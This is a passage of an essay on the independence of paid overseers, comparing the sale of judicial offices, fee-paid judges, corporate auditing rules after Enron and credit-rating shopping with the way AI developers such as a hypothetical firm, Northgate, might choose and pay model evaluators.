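Montesquieu defended the sale of offices in book V of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), though only for monarchies. He thought it would encourage families to take up public work as a hereditary trade, which few people would do out of virtue alone, and that it made the ranks of society more stable. He also doubted that a king who stopped selling offices would fill them on merit. Needy courtiers would sell their influence over his choices instead, and Montesquieu expected chance to produce better officials than the king would. Plato had compared the sale of offices to choosing a ship's pilot for his money, but Montesquieu replied that Plato was describing a republic founded on virtue.

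Montesquieu had a conflict of interest, since he had inherited a judgeship in Bordeaux from his uncle and later sold it. That is a reason to check his argument for selling offices carefully, but it doesn't refute it. The argument holds wherever the appointing power would choose even worse people than the market does.

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, made a financial case for selling public offices in *The Rationale of Reward* (1825). He reasoned that if the public benefits when an official accepts low pay, it benefits more when he works for nothing and most when he pays for the post. People will bid for an office only if it is worth more to them than it costs, so a high price shows that the state has been overpaying. Selling the office returns the excess to taxpayers. The argument works only if the money goes to the treasury, and it assumes that the state can measure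 the quality of the work. Bentham later proposed examining candidates first and letting only the qualified ones bid, which partly answers the objection that buyers may be unfit for office.

The argument most relevant to oversight is that owning their offices made French judges hard to dismiss. Royal edicts took effect only after the parlements, France's high courts, registered them, and the judges could protest and delay. A minister who wanted to remove these judges had to deal with people who had bought their seats, or whose families had bought them generations earlier.

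This protection had limits. In 1771 Chancellor Maupeou exiled the judges of the Parlement of Paris and replaced them with salaried judges who neither bought their posts nor charged litigants. Many people called this despotism, but Voltaire welcomed it. Three years later a new king, Louis XVI, dismissed Maupeou and restored the old court. Maupeou's judges had fewer financial conflicts of interest than their predecessors, but they lost their seats soon after his dismissal.

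### Paying a judge only for convictions

A judge can also have a stake in the verdict without having bought the post. The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, Ohio allowed village mayors to try alcohol offences from anywhere in their county without a jury. The mayor of North College Hill, a village of 1,104 people in a county of more than half a million, convicted Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor collected $12 in costs, which he would not have received if he had acquitted Tumey. Over about seven months, such costs earned him roughly $100 a month on top of his salary.

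The village also had a financial interest in convictions. Its court collected more than $20,000 in fines between May and December 1923. About $9,000 went to the state and about $7,200 to the village's general and safety funds. Much of the rest went to the detectives, who received 15 per cent of each fine, and the prosecuting lawyer, who received 10 per cent. When a majority of the village's voters signed a petition against the arrangement, the mayor answered that he would keep the court going if the village needed the money, and otherwise would not.

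The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the trial had denied Tumey due process of law, the fair procedure that the US Constitution guarantees. It ruled that a procedure is unfair if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to favour one side, so Tumey did not have to show that the mayor had given in to it. The justices accepted that some mayors would ignore the $12, but thought a fair system could not depend on them. They also gave no weight to the state's argument that Tumey was plainly guilty and had received the minimum fine.

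Ohio argued that the payments were customary and too small to matter. The Court found no English precedent for paying a judge only when he convicted. Under a law of 1388, justices of the peace received four shillings a day regardless of the result. The Court did accept that an interest can be too small to count. A South Carolina court had allowed a city judge to impose a fine of up to $20 for the city's benefit, because his share as one of many thousands of residents was almost nothing.

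The mayor's responsibility for the village's finances was a reason to disqualify him even without the $12. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a conviction by a mayor who received the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted and had only a remote connection to the city's finances. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), however, the Court ruled against a mayor who took no personal share of the fines, because he was responsible for the village's finances and his court supplied a substantial part of the village's income. The village argued that the driver he had convicted could get a new trial elsewhere, but the majority held that a defendant is entitled to an impartial judge at the first trial. Two justices dissented.

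Neither *Tumey* nor *Ward* requires everyone in law enforcement to be disinterested. In *Tumey*, the Court said that legislatures may reward informers and often ought to encourage prosecutions. An informer who exaggerates to earn a reward still has to persuade a judge, whereas the mayor's findings of fact were almost final. An appeal court could overturn them only if they were so clearly wrong that they suggested a mistake, bias or deliberate neglect of duty.

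### From fees to salaries

Section 209 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime for an executive branch employee to accept a private supplement to a government salary for government work, and a crime to pay one. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that anyone asked for a favour. Congress passed the original version in 1917, after members objected to private foundations paying people who worked at the federal Bureau of Education.

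In 1960 a committee of the New York City Bar described the dangers of letting an outsider pay part of an employee's income. The outsider can threaten to stop paying, and the employee may favour the outsider even without a threat. The arrangement also looks bad to colleagues and the public. There are similar reasons to worry when AI developers pay their evaluators, who may give in to pressure or favour the developer unconsciously.

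The ban has gaps. State and local governments may contribute to a federal salary, employees may stay in a former employer's pension plan, and people who serve the government without pay are exempt. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the ban did not apply to payments Boeing had made to five executives who were leaving for government jobs, because Boeing paid the money before they became federal employees. An official can therefore start work with a large payment from a company that does business with the government, although the company can no longer threaten to withhold it.

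The law on salary supplements is written for officials who have salaries, but for much of American history many did not. In *The Banishment of the Profit Motive from American Government*, the legal historian Nicholas Parrillo (2014) divides the payments they received instead into two kinds. "Facilitative payments" were fees for services that people wanted, such as processing a citizenship application. "Bounties" were rewards for doing things to people that they didn't want, such as catching tax evaders or winning convictions.

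Facilitative payments made officials treat the public as customers. Clerks who earned a fee for each new citizen interpreted the law generously, and they naturalised immigrants faster and more willingly than their salaried successors. Land officers did the same for settlers who wanted homesteads. Parrillo regards this service as a real benefit, but it became politically unsustainable around 1900, when groups opposed to the customers' interests organised. Opponents of immigration wanted examiners who would lose no income by refusing an applicant, and conservationists wanted the same of land agents.

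According to a Boston Review essay on Parrillo's book, Adam Smith argued that English courts funded by fees competed for cases by being quick and impartial. But competition for cases makes judges impartial only if both sides choose the court. In England the plaintiff usually chose where to sue, so a court that wanted more cases had a reason to please plaintiffs. The legal historian Daniel Klerman has argued that English judges did favour plaintiffs for as long as fees made up much of their income.

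Bounties produced plenty of enforcement, but people resisted unpopular laws as much as before, and possibly more. Parrillo explains this with modern research suggesting that people comply more readily with officials who they believe have no personal stake. Legislators switched to salaries partly to earn the public's trust.

### How far the analogy reaches

One fear about selling offices is that buyers will squeeze the public to get their money back. This mostly doesn't apply to AI evaluators, because the developer pays them and they normally have no purchase price to recover. The exception is low-balling, in which an evaluator offers a discount to win a client. The discount is a kind of purchase price, and the evaluator can recover it only by keeping the client.

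Letting a developer choose its auditor also risks giving the job to an unfit firm, one chosen for leniency rather than wealth. In this respect it is worse than an auction. A king who sold a judgeship wanted a high price and had little reason to care how the buyer would settle a quarrel between two farmers. The developer Northgate cares a great deal what the testing firm Alder concludes about its model, and it can choose a lenient firm.

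The officeholder's obligation to his patron applies most directly to AI, and may be stronger there than it was in France. A French judge who had bought his seat owned it, and he could rule against the king without losing his investment unless the king was willing to have a major political fight. Alder, by contrast, has to win Northgate's business again with each new model.

A fixed fee makes Alder more like the salaried mayor in *Dugan* than the one in *Tumey*, because its payment for the current test doesn't depend on the result, though its chance of future work may. If a judge's future income depended on pleasing one side in this way, it would be hard to deny a "possible temptation".

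*Tumey* doesn't settle what the law should require of evaluators. The right to an impartial judge protects people whom the state may fine or imprison, and Alder can do neither to Northgate. The incentives also differ, since the mayor profited by being harsh and Alder would profit by being lenient. The public bears the risk, but it isn't a party to the contract and has no obvious way to object to the choice of evaluator. *Ward* also applies only partly, because a second, independent test of a model can't make the first one impartial but can catch a danger that the first one missed.

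The Court's distinction between judges and informers is more useful. If a developer pays outside hackers for each flaw they find, the hackers' eagerness to report flaws does little harm, because engineers can check whether a reported flaw is real. A report that a model has no serious flaws is much harder to check. An overseer is closer to a judge when other people rely on the conclusion without repeating the work, and there is then more reason to worry about who pays the overseer.

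The ban on salary supplements is a closer model than the bans on selling offices, because it applies to flat payments from an interested outsider. It would stop a developer from topping up the salary of a regular employee at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Congress was able to ban outside pay because the Treasury was already paying federal staff. A similar ban for private evaluators would reduce their number unless they had another source of money.

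Changing who pays an overseer also doesn't determine who can remove them. Alexander Hamilton treated these as separate problems when he defended the proposed US Constitution in *The Federalist* in 1788. Federal judges would keep their posts during good behaviour, but he thought they also needed salaries that Congress couldn't cut, because "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". The table shows how often officials have had one protection without the other.

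| Overseer or official | Source of income | Who can end the appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge in a French parlement | A return on the purchase price, plus litigants' fees | The Crown, at great cost |
| Mayor in *Tumey* | A village salary, plus costs from people he convicted | Voters |
| Salaried district attorney | A fixed public salary | Voters |
| US federal judge | A salary that Congress can't cut | Congress, by impeachment |
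| AI evaluator on a renewable contract | The developer | The developer |

French judges were hard to remove, but they had a financial reason to prolong lawsuits because litigants paid them. After American district attorneys moved to salaries, they no longer earned a fee for every conviction, but their jobs were insecure because, as Parrillo points out, they still faced election every few years. He found that officials often received salaries without job security, or long before they had it.

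A rule that made an AI developer's safety officer hard to dismiss would still let the developer set the officer's pay and bonus. If an industry levy paid Alder's fee, Northgate could still replace Alder. A five-year contract that Northgate couldn't cancel would protect Alder for most of the term, until renewal drew near.

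## Rules separating company auditors from their clients

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish yearly accounts audited by an outside accounting firm. The company pays that firm and can replace it, so company auditors worry about renewal much as Alder does with Northgate. The United States and the European Union have written detailed rules to reduce the client's influence over its auditor. Most of the American rules date from 2002, so researchers have had more than twenty years to study them.

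### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000. About $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for other services, including consulting. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work. It also advised on the partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. William Powers, a law school dean who led an investigation for Enron's board, found that Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these deals.

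Andersen's staff noticed problems at Enron. In 1997 they proposed corrections of $51 million, then let Enron leave them out as too small to matter, although Enron's reported profit that year was only $105 million. In February 2001 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to their notes, they discussed its aggressive accounting and the prospect of fees reaching $100 million a year. They decided to keep it. Carl Bass, a partner who advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron's managers complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in March.

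Enron announced large losses in October 2001, and Andersen's Enron team shredded documents until a subpoena arrived in November. Enron then cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by almost $600 million and went bankrupt in December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff.

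*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) treats Andersen's audit of Enron as a clear warning that financial dependence undermines oversight. That reading is reasonable, but the fees don't explain everything. Enron supplied less than 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from exposure than from Enron's departure. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his career on Enron and had a lot to lose if it left. This would have been true even if Andersen had never sold Enron any consulting, because the audit alone brought in $25 million a year.

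### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Before Enron collapsed, American accountants mostly supervised themselves. Firms reviewed one another's work under a Public Oversight Board that the profession paid for. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wanted that board to check whether the big firms were obeying the independence rules, but a committee of the profession's association refused to fund the work. The U.S. Congress replaced this system in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

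Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems, valuing assets, internal auditing, recruiting managers and giving legal advice. An auditor that did these jobs would be checking its own work, making the client's decisions or arguing the client's case. Auditors may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it first.

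Section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it to step aside after five years. This weakens personal loyalty and lets someone new examine the accounts. But the new partner comes from the same firm, which can keep the client and its fees for decades.

Section 206 sets a cooling-off period by barring a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accountant worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Auditors who hope to be hired by a client have a reason to be lenient with it. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen, its auditor.

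Under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a listed company's managers no longer formally choose the auditor or set the auditor's pay. An audit committee does both, and its members are directors who don't work for the company and can't take consulting fees from it. The committee also settles disputes between the managers and the auditor. In practice, managers have kept some influence. In a 2010 study by Jeffrey Cohen, Ganesh Krishnamoorthy and Arnold Wright, many of the 30 experienced auditors interviewed described management as still the driving force in hiring and dismissing auditors.

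The Act lets companies dismiss an auditor, but an older SEC rule makes it awkward to do so over an unwelcome finding. The company must promptly announce the change and describe any serious disagreement with the auditor from the past two years. The departing auditor then writes a public letter that confirms or disputes the company's account.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB, to set auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Under Section 109, listed companies and securities brokers fund the board through a levy, with each company's share based on its market value. An audit firm therefore can't cut the board's income by threatening to withdraw, as the profession did in 2000. But each company still pays its own auditor.

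Specific bans can't cover every tie, so the SEC also applies a general standard. The SEC (2021) will not treat an auditor as independent if the auditor can't judge impartially, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the facts would conclude that it can't. The standard therefore covers independence in fact and in appearance. In a release explaining its rules, the SEC quotes a 1984 Supreme Court opinion, which reasoned that accounts must be accurate and the public must also perceive them as accurate. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), an industry body, notes that the SEC left the general standard unchanged when it later amended the detailed rules.

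### The European Union's rules

The European Union's 2014 Audit Regulation, which took effect in 2016, goes further than American law. It requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change accounting firms as well as partners. The table compares the regulation and its accompanying directive with the American rules.

| Matter | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other services to the client | A list of bans, with no cap on the rest | A list of bans, and a cap on the rest at 70% of the average audit fee over three years |
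| Lead partner's maximum term | Five years | Seven years |
| Accounting firm's maximum term | None | Ten years, which countries may extend to 20 after a public tender or 24 for joint audits |
| Gap before a lead partner may join the client's management | One year | Two years |
| Dismissal | The company must disclose any serious disagreement | The company needs proper grounds, and a disagreement over accounting isn't one |
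| Reliance on one client | No fixed limit | The client's audit committee must review the risk if one client supplies over 15% of the firm's fees for three years |
| Who pays the auditor | The company | The company |

With an average audit fee of $25 million, the cap would have limited Andersen to selling Enron $17.5 million of other services a year, instead of $27 million. Andersen's total income from Enron would still have been $42.5 million. Compulsory rotation reduces the quasi-rent from each client, but a firm can still want to keep the client until rotation.

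The rules didn't prevent the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, in 2020. EY (Ernst & Young) had audited Wirecard for about a decade before investigators found that €1.9 billion on the company's books probably didn't exist. Germany then stopped letting audit firms keep a client for more than ten years.

### Studies of consulting fees

In early 2001, the SEC started requiring companies to publish what they paid their auditors, which gave researchers data on American fees. In a 2002 study, Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson used 3,074 of the first disclosures to examine whether companies that bought more non-audit services from their auditors also manipulated their profits more.

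Nobody can observe manipulation directly, so they used two substitutes. One was whether a company's profit exactly met or barely beat analysts' forecasts, which can mean that managers adjusted it to reach the forecast. The other was discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash, such as a sale whose buyer will pay next year. If a company reports $100 million in profit but only $70 million in cash, its accruals are $30 million. If a statistical model predicts accruals of $22 million for such a company, the remaining $8 million is discretionary, meaning that the managers' choices may explain it.

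Companies that spent relatively more on non-audit services from their auditors had larger discretionary accruals and were more likely to report earnings just above analysts' forecasts. Companies that paid higher audit fees showed the opposite pattern. Share prices also fell slightly when companies disclosed high non-audit fees, so investors seem to have cared a little about whether auditors appeared independent.

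Also in 2002, Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam studied going-concern warnings, which an auditor must add to its opinion when it doubts that a company will survive the coming year. The decision is the auditor's alone, but clients hate these warnings because they may alarm lenders and suppliers. Among 1,158 financially distressed companies, 96 received a first warning, and companies that paid higher non-audit or total fees were not significantly less likely to receive one. The researchers concluded that auditors' fear of lawsuits and lost reputation outweighed their wish to keep the fees.

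These results are compatible. A distressed client offers little future business and is quite likely to go bankrupt, and its investors may then sue the auditor. A going-concern study therefore looks at auditors when they have the least to gain from leniency. A healthy client that wants help meeting a forecast offers many more years of fees, with little chance that anyone will challenge a generous estimate. The study also had only 96 warnings, so it could have missed a modest effect.

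Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew (2003) challenged the first study more directly. They used data from the same year but adjusted the accruals for each company's recent performance. They found no link between fees and whether companies met forecasts. The remaining link between non-audit fees and accruals came from companies whose accruals lowered their profits, which a client is unlikely to pressure its auditor to allow.

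David Larcker and Scott Richardson (2004) partly reconciled the earlier findings. In more than 5,000 company-years, they again found that a high share of non-audit fees was associated with unusual accruals, but only in a cluster of companies making up about 8.5 per cent of the sample. These companies tended to have weaker boards and fewer large institutional investors. Consulting fees may therefore do most of their harm in companies where others monitor managers less closely.

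William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz (2004) examined the services that Congress had banned. Using confidential fee records for 1995 to 2000, they compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that didn't. Companies that bought computer-system design or internal auditing from their auditors were not significantly more likely to make corrections. Those that bought tax services had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful. There was some link between corrections and a leftover category of unspecified services, but it is hard to interpret. The evidence for this part of the Act is weaker than the Enron story suggests.

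### Studies of rotation

Long auditor-client relationships don't seem to make audits worse on average. James Myers, Linda Myers and Thomas Omer (2003) studied more than 40,000 company-years and found that companies with long-serving auditors had less extreme accruals. Joseph Carcello and Albert Nagy (2004) found that fraud was more common in an auditor's first three years with a client than in later years. But companies chose when to change auditors, and a company planning dubious accounting might well change auditors first.

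Italy offers a better test, because it has forced listed companies to change accounting firms every nine years since the 1970s. Mara Cameran, Jere Francis and colleagues (2015) found that incoming firms charged 16 per cent less than their predecessors in the first year, although they worked 17 per cent more hours. They later raised their fees enough to recover the discount. Reported profits were also less reliable in an incoming firm's first three years with a client than afterwards. Compulsory rotation therefore had drawbacks, and it encouraged low-balling.

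Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, had to replace its auditor, Grant Thornton, in 1999, but got around the requirement by keeping the firm as auditor of some subsidiaries. Managers moved much of their fraud into one of these subsidiaries, which claimed to have almost €4 billion in a bank account that didn't exist. The new group auditor relied partly on Grant Thornton's work, and the fraud continued until 2003.

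Andersen's collapse forced more than a thousand American companies to find new auditors at once. Jennifer Blouin, Barbara Grein and Brian Rountree (2007) compared former clients that followed their Andersen team to its next firm with those that switched to unconnected auditors. Switching brought no clear improvement in the companies' accounts. The comparison isn't a fair experiment, however, because each company chose whether to follow its old team, and all of them knew that investors were scrutinizing anyone connected with Andersen.

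The research on changing partners within a firm is more mixed. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang (2014) used unusual data from China on how often auditors made clients correct their draft accounts. They found that corrections rose in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and again in the successor's first year. It makes sense for partners to be stricter when a colleague will soon review their work. But Brandon Gipper, Luzi Hail and Christian Leuz (2021), using confidential PCAOB data on American audits, found little sign that a new partner improved audit quality or that quality declined over a partner's five-year term.

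In the United States, section 207 of the Act required a study of firm rotation. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported in 2003 that most large accounting firms and large companies expected the costs to exceed the benefits. Both groups had an interest in that answer. The PCAOB raised rotation again in 2011, but the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid it, and the board dropped the proposal.

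### Why the studies can't isolate the effect of payment

Most of these studies compare companies that chose different arrangements. A company buying competitors and entering new markets needs more consulting and also has more unusual accounts, for innocent reasons. Researchers can adjust for size, growth and debt, but not for a manager's private intentions. Fees paid after an audit are also hard to interpret. Allen Blay and Marshall Geiger (2013) reported that distressed companies were less likely to get a going-concern warning if they later paid their auditor higher fees. The higher fees could be a reward for leniency, or the auditors could have correctly identified which companies would recover and grow.

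Audit quality is also hard to measure. Estimates of discretionary accruals depend on the statistical model, and the same company can be classified as suspicious under one model and ordinary under another. A correction to the accounts appears in the data only if someone finds the error, so researchers will count an audit as good if the auditor and client successfully hide a problem.

The most serious gap is that every company in these studies pays its auditor. Researchers can compare clients that pay higher and lower fees, or auditors who do and don't sell consulting, but they have no listed companies where a neutral body chose and paid the auditor. A finding that consulting does no additional harm would therefore not show that auditing is sound when the client pays for it.

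Inspection is easier to study because some governments blocked it. Some foreign companies listed in the United States use auditors in countries that refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, as China did for many years. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared these auditors with those the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors subject to inspection issued more going-concern warnings, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and allowed less earnings management. Neither the client nor the auditor decided whether inspectors could visit, so this is better evidence of cause than most fee studies offer. It suggests that a paid auditor works more carefully when someone the client doesn't pay may check the files.

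### The oversight board in 2026

The PCAOB's latest inspection results look excellent for the four largest firms. Its reports count audits with deficiencies so serious that, in the board's view, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
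|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

EY credited its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is more sceptical. The Big Four's combined rate fell from 20 per cent to 8 per cent, when its earlier trend would have taken it to between 14 and 17 per cent. The essay calculates that so large a drop would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The board had also dated all four firms' reports on the same day a year earlier, but this time it dated two in May, PwC's in June and EY's in late July. The essay suggests that firms may have persuaded the board to remove some of its inspectors'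 findings, but says this is speculation because the law keeps the process secret.

Other explanations remain open. The board chooses most audits for inspection because they look risky, so picking them differently could change the rate. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns against comparing years for this reason. Inspectors also still found problems in 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). However, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators in other countries have found faults in more listed-company audits since 2022, while the American numbers were falling.

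The doubts arise partly from who controls the board. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its budget and levy each year. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) cut the budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, and the levy by 18.4 per cent, to $306 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the levy a tax on public companies and brokers. The same month the SEC (2026) named a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, and three other members to the five-seat board. Logothetis had spent forty years at EY before he retired in 2019. Nothing public suggests that he influenced EY's inspection results, but a long career at an inspected firm can make outsiders wonder. The CLS Blue Sky Blog essay calls for Congress to ask whether former Big Four staff had any role in their old firms' reports.

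The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a rule that would have made the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the board planned to close its investor advocate's office. Some of the board's enforcement work may be moving to the SEC, which announced a unit in August that will cover auditors' independence among other matters, according to Mondaq's *SEC Forms Beefed Up Enforcement Unit To Focus On Public Companies* (2026). That might speed up some cases, because the PCAOB has to keep its investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant complained that firms drag them out to delay publicity, according to National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

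The PCAOB has so far survived challenges in the courts and Congress. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rules that protected its members from dismissal but let the board continue. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. Two anonymous auditors facing discipline sued the board, in cases filed in 2024 and 2025, over its funding, its appointments and its power to fine people without a jury. Their lawyers at the New Civil Liberties Alliance objected in *NCLA Seeks to Stop Public Company Accounting Oversight Board’s Unlawful Prosecutions* (2025) that the board raises and spends money without any involvement by Congress. A federal district court ruled for the board on 30 September 2026, according to Plotnick's *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win* (2026). Perera's *Asia-Based Accountants Say PCAOB Overstepped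 Authority* (2026) reports another suit, filed in November, over the board's demand that three accountants travel to Washington at their own expense.

A different case may matter more for the board's independence. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that a president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. Bracewell's *Spring 2026 Supreme Court Decisions* (2026) interprets the ruling as covering most independent agencies, with a likely exception for the central bank. If it covers the SEC, a president can replace the commissioners who choose the PCAOB's members and set its budget. Although the levy protects the board from the firms it inspects, those firms might still influence it by persuading politicians.

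### Which rules AI could borrow

Several of these rules would work for AI evaluators without much change. A developer could promise not to buy consulting from its evaluator, and a law could require the same. If Alder helped design Northgate's safeguards, it shouldn't also test them. The evidence that consulting harms financial audits is mixed, but a firm that sells little besides testing would lose little revenue under such a ban.

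The rule on announcing an auditor's departure may be the easiest to copy, because it doesn't require anyone to agree first on what counts as a dangerous model. Northgate would have to announce that it had dropped Alder and describe any disagreement about the findings, and Alder could reply in public. The rule would do less about a developer that keeps its evaluator but gives it a smaller job next time.

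Cooling-off periods would also carry over to AI auditing, though they would be a greater burden in a small field. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions, so that people who leave a developer also wait before auditing it. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees often keep shares they can't sell for years. A one-year wait doesn't remove that financial interest, so it would make more sense to bar shareholders from the audit until they have sold their shares.

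Rotation is a poor fit for AI evaluation for now. Alder has eight employees, so a new lead tester would probably have worked on the last test. Koivula and Tlaie propose making developers change assessors after a set period, but that requires other competent firms. If four firms could do the work, but one had reached its term limit and another advised the developer, two would remain. One more conflict would leave a single firm, which could charge what it liked. Large companies already face this problem in choosing among the Big Four. The Italian results suggest that a new evaluator would also miss more at first, and a developer might release several models before the evaluator had learned its systems.

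An oversight board funded by its own levy could inspect AI auditors, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit body of this kind with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation. But a PCAOB inspector can fault an audit because written standards specify what evidence accountants need. Accountants also have settled rules for reporting a sale or a debt. An inspector reading Alder's report would have no comparable rule for deciding whether six successes in 40 attempts make an ability "limited" or "serious". The inspector could still check whether Alder kept its records, followed its own test plan and reported every attempt, which would be a useful start while the field develops better standards.

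Audit committees would be the hardest to reproduce. Their members have legal duties to the company and its shareholders, who lose money when the accounts are false, so the committee overseeing the auditor has a reason to want an honest one. A committee of outside directors at Northgate could take the choice of evaluator away from the managers who want to launch the model. But a dangerous model may hurt mostly people who own no Northgate shares, while its shareholders profit from an early release. Directors who served those shareholders faithfully could still prefer a lenient evaluator, unless the law also gave them a duty to the public.

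## Clients that choose their certifier, from credit ratings to licensed AI verifiers

A listed American company has one auditor at a time and must announce when it dismisses that auditor. Companies that sell bonds have had more freedom, because they could ask several credit rating agencies for an opinion and publish only the ones they liked. Economists call this shopping, and it can push ratings up even if every agency is honest. This matters for AI because lawmakers in Congress and several American states want private organisations to check developers, and their plans generally let the developer choose which one.

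### How a bank shopped for a rating

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale that starts at AAA for the safest debts. Each step on the scale is called a notch. Investors originally paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

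Shopping for ratings was easiest with mortgage securities in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank would bundle several thousand home loans and divide the borrowers' payments into slices, with the owners of the safest slice paid first. It then described the bundle to two or three rating agencies. Each agency ran the loans through its model and told the bank informally how much it would rate AAA. The bank hired the agency with the most generous answer, or often the two most generous. Those agencies published their ratings and collected their fees when the securities went on sale. An agency that wasn't hired usually earned little or nothing, and investors never saw its opinion.

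Suppose a bank is selling $1 billion of securities. One agency would rate $800 million of them AAA, and another would rate only $770 million AAA. Buyers accept lower interest on AAA debt, so the bank would pay less interest on $30 million of debt by hiring the first agency. An analyst at the second agency could keep the lower figure and lose the fee, or look for a reason to raise the figure.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that the rating agencies had no reason to behave differently, because turning business away would have lost them market share at once, while any penalty would come about a decade later and be too small to threaten their survival. The largest settlements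 fit this argument. S&P paid about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's about $864 million in 2017, and both are still among the largest rating agencies.

### Biased ratings from honest raters

Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that ratings can be biased even if no analyst gives in to pressure. In their model, every agency honestly reports an estimate that is right on average but contains some error, and the issuer publishes the highest one. The published rating is therefore usually the one that errs most in the issuer's favor, and investors who treat it as unbiased pay too much.

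This bias grows as the agencies disagree more. If their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one notch, the best of two ratings will be about 0.6 notches too high on average, and the best of three about 0.8. Doubling the errors doubles the bias. Skreta and Veldkamp used this to explain why shopping became a serious problem with complicated mortgage securities, after decades in which agencies had mostly rated simpler bonds and tended to agree.

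The same arithmetic applies to Northgate, the imaginary developer whose model completed a step of a cyberattack in six of 40 attempts, and it shows that shopping for opinions helps a developer most when the science is unsettled. Suppose the evidence is so balanced that an honest testing firm is equally likely to call this ability "limited" or "serious". If Northgate could get opinions from three such firms and publish whichever it preferred, it would have an 87.5 per cent chance of getting at least one "limited". If the evidence were so clear that only one firm in 50 would write "limited", the chance would be about 6 per cent.

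AI developers can't get free preliminary opinions as banks did, because a serious evaluation takes weeks and may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. That sum is small for a company spending billions on its models, but the company would also want to avoid the delay. Northgate would more likely shop by comparing the firms' past reports and hiring only the most lenient one.

Skreta and Veldkamp assume that agencies are honest, but *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, lets agencies inflate their ratings. An agency in the model weighs today's fee against the damage to its reputation if a bond it rated highly defaults. It has more reason to inflate ratings when many investors take them at face value, and during booms, when defaults are rare and fees are plentiful.

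Competition can make matters worse in this model because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can buy another's. Under some conditions, investors as a group do better with one agency than with two, even though the more sophisticated ones benefit from a second opinion. The harm comes from letting issuers hide unfavourable opinions, so Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro suggest charging issuers before they learn the rating and publishing every rating they commission. In 2008 the three largest agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for preliminary reviews of mortgage securities even when the bank hired someone else. An agency could then earn some income from a review the bank disliked, but the bank could still choose a competitor for the published rating.

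### Tests of payment and competition

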